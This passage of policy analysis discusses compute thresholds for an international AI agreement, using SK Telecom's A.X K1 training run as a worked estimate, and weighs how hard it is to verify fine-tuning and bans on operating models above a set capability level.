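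Even a country that trains its own model could stay well below that limit. A South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch in about 73 days on no more than 1,536 chips. A common estimate of the calculations in a training run is six times the number of parameters active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fiftieth of the limit. But if algorithms keep halving the computing required every eight months, a run an eighth as large will produce an equally capable model after two years, so negotiators would have to lower the limit over time.

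Adapting a model is harder to classify. Training one on Khmer or the layout of a ministry's logs is harmless. But a state could also further train a strong open-weight model to be exceptionally good at writing exploits while staying far below any limit on computing. The agreement could forbid training aimed at attack and require members to report large adaptations. Inspectors would find compliance much harder to check than the number of chips, because the same flaws and exploits can be used to train a model for attack or defence.

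A promise not to operate models above a fixed level of ability would cause more trouble. Open-weight models have been matching the best closed ones within about half a year, so the promise would soon bar the state from running models that any attacker could download for free.
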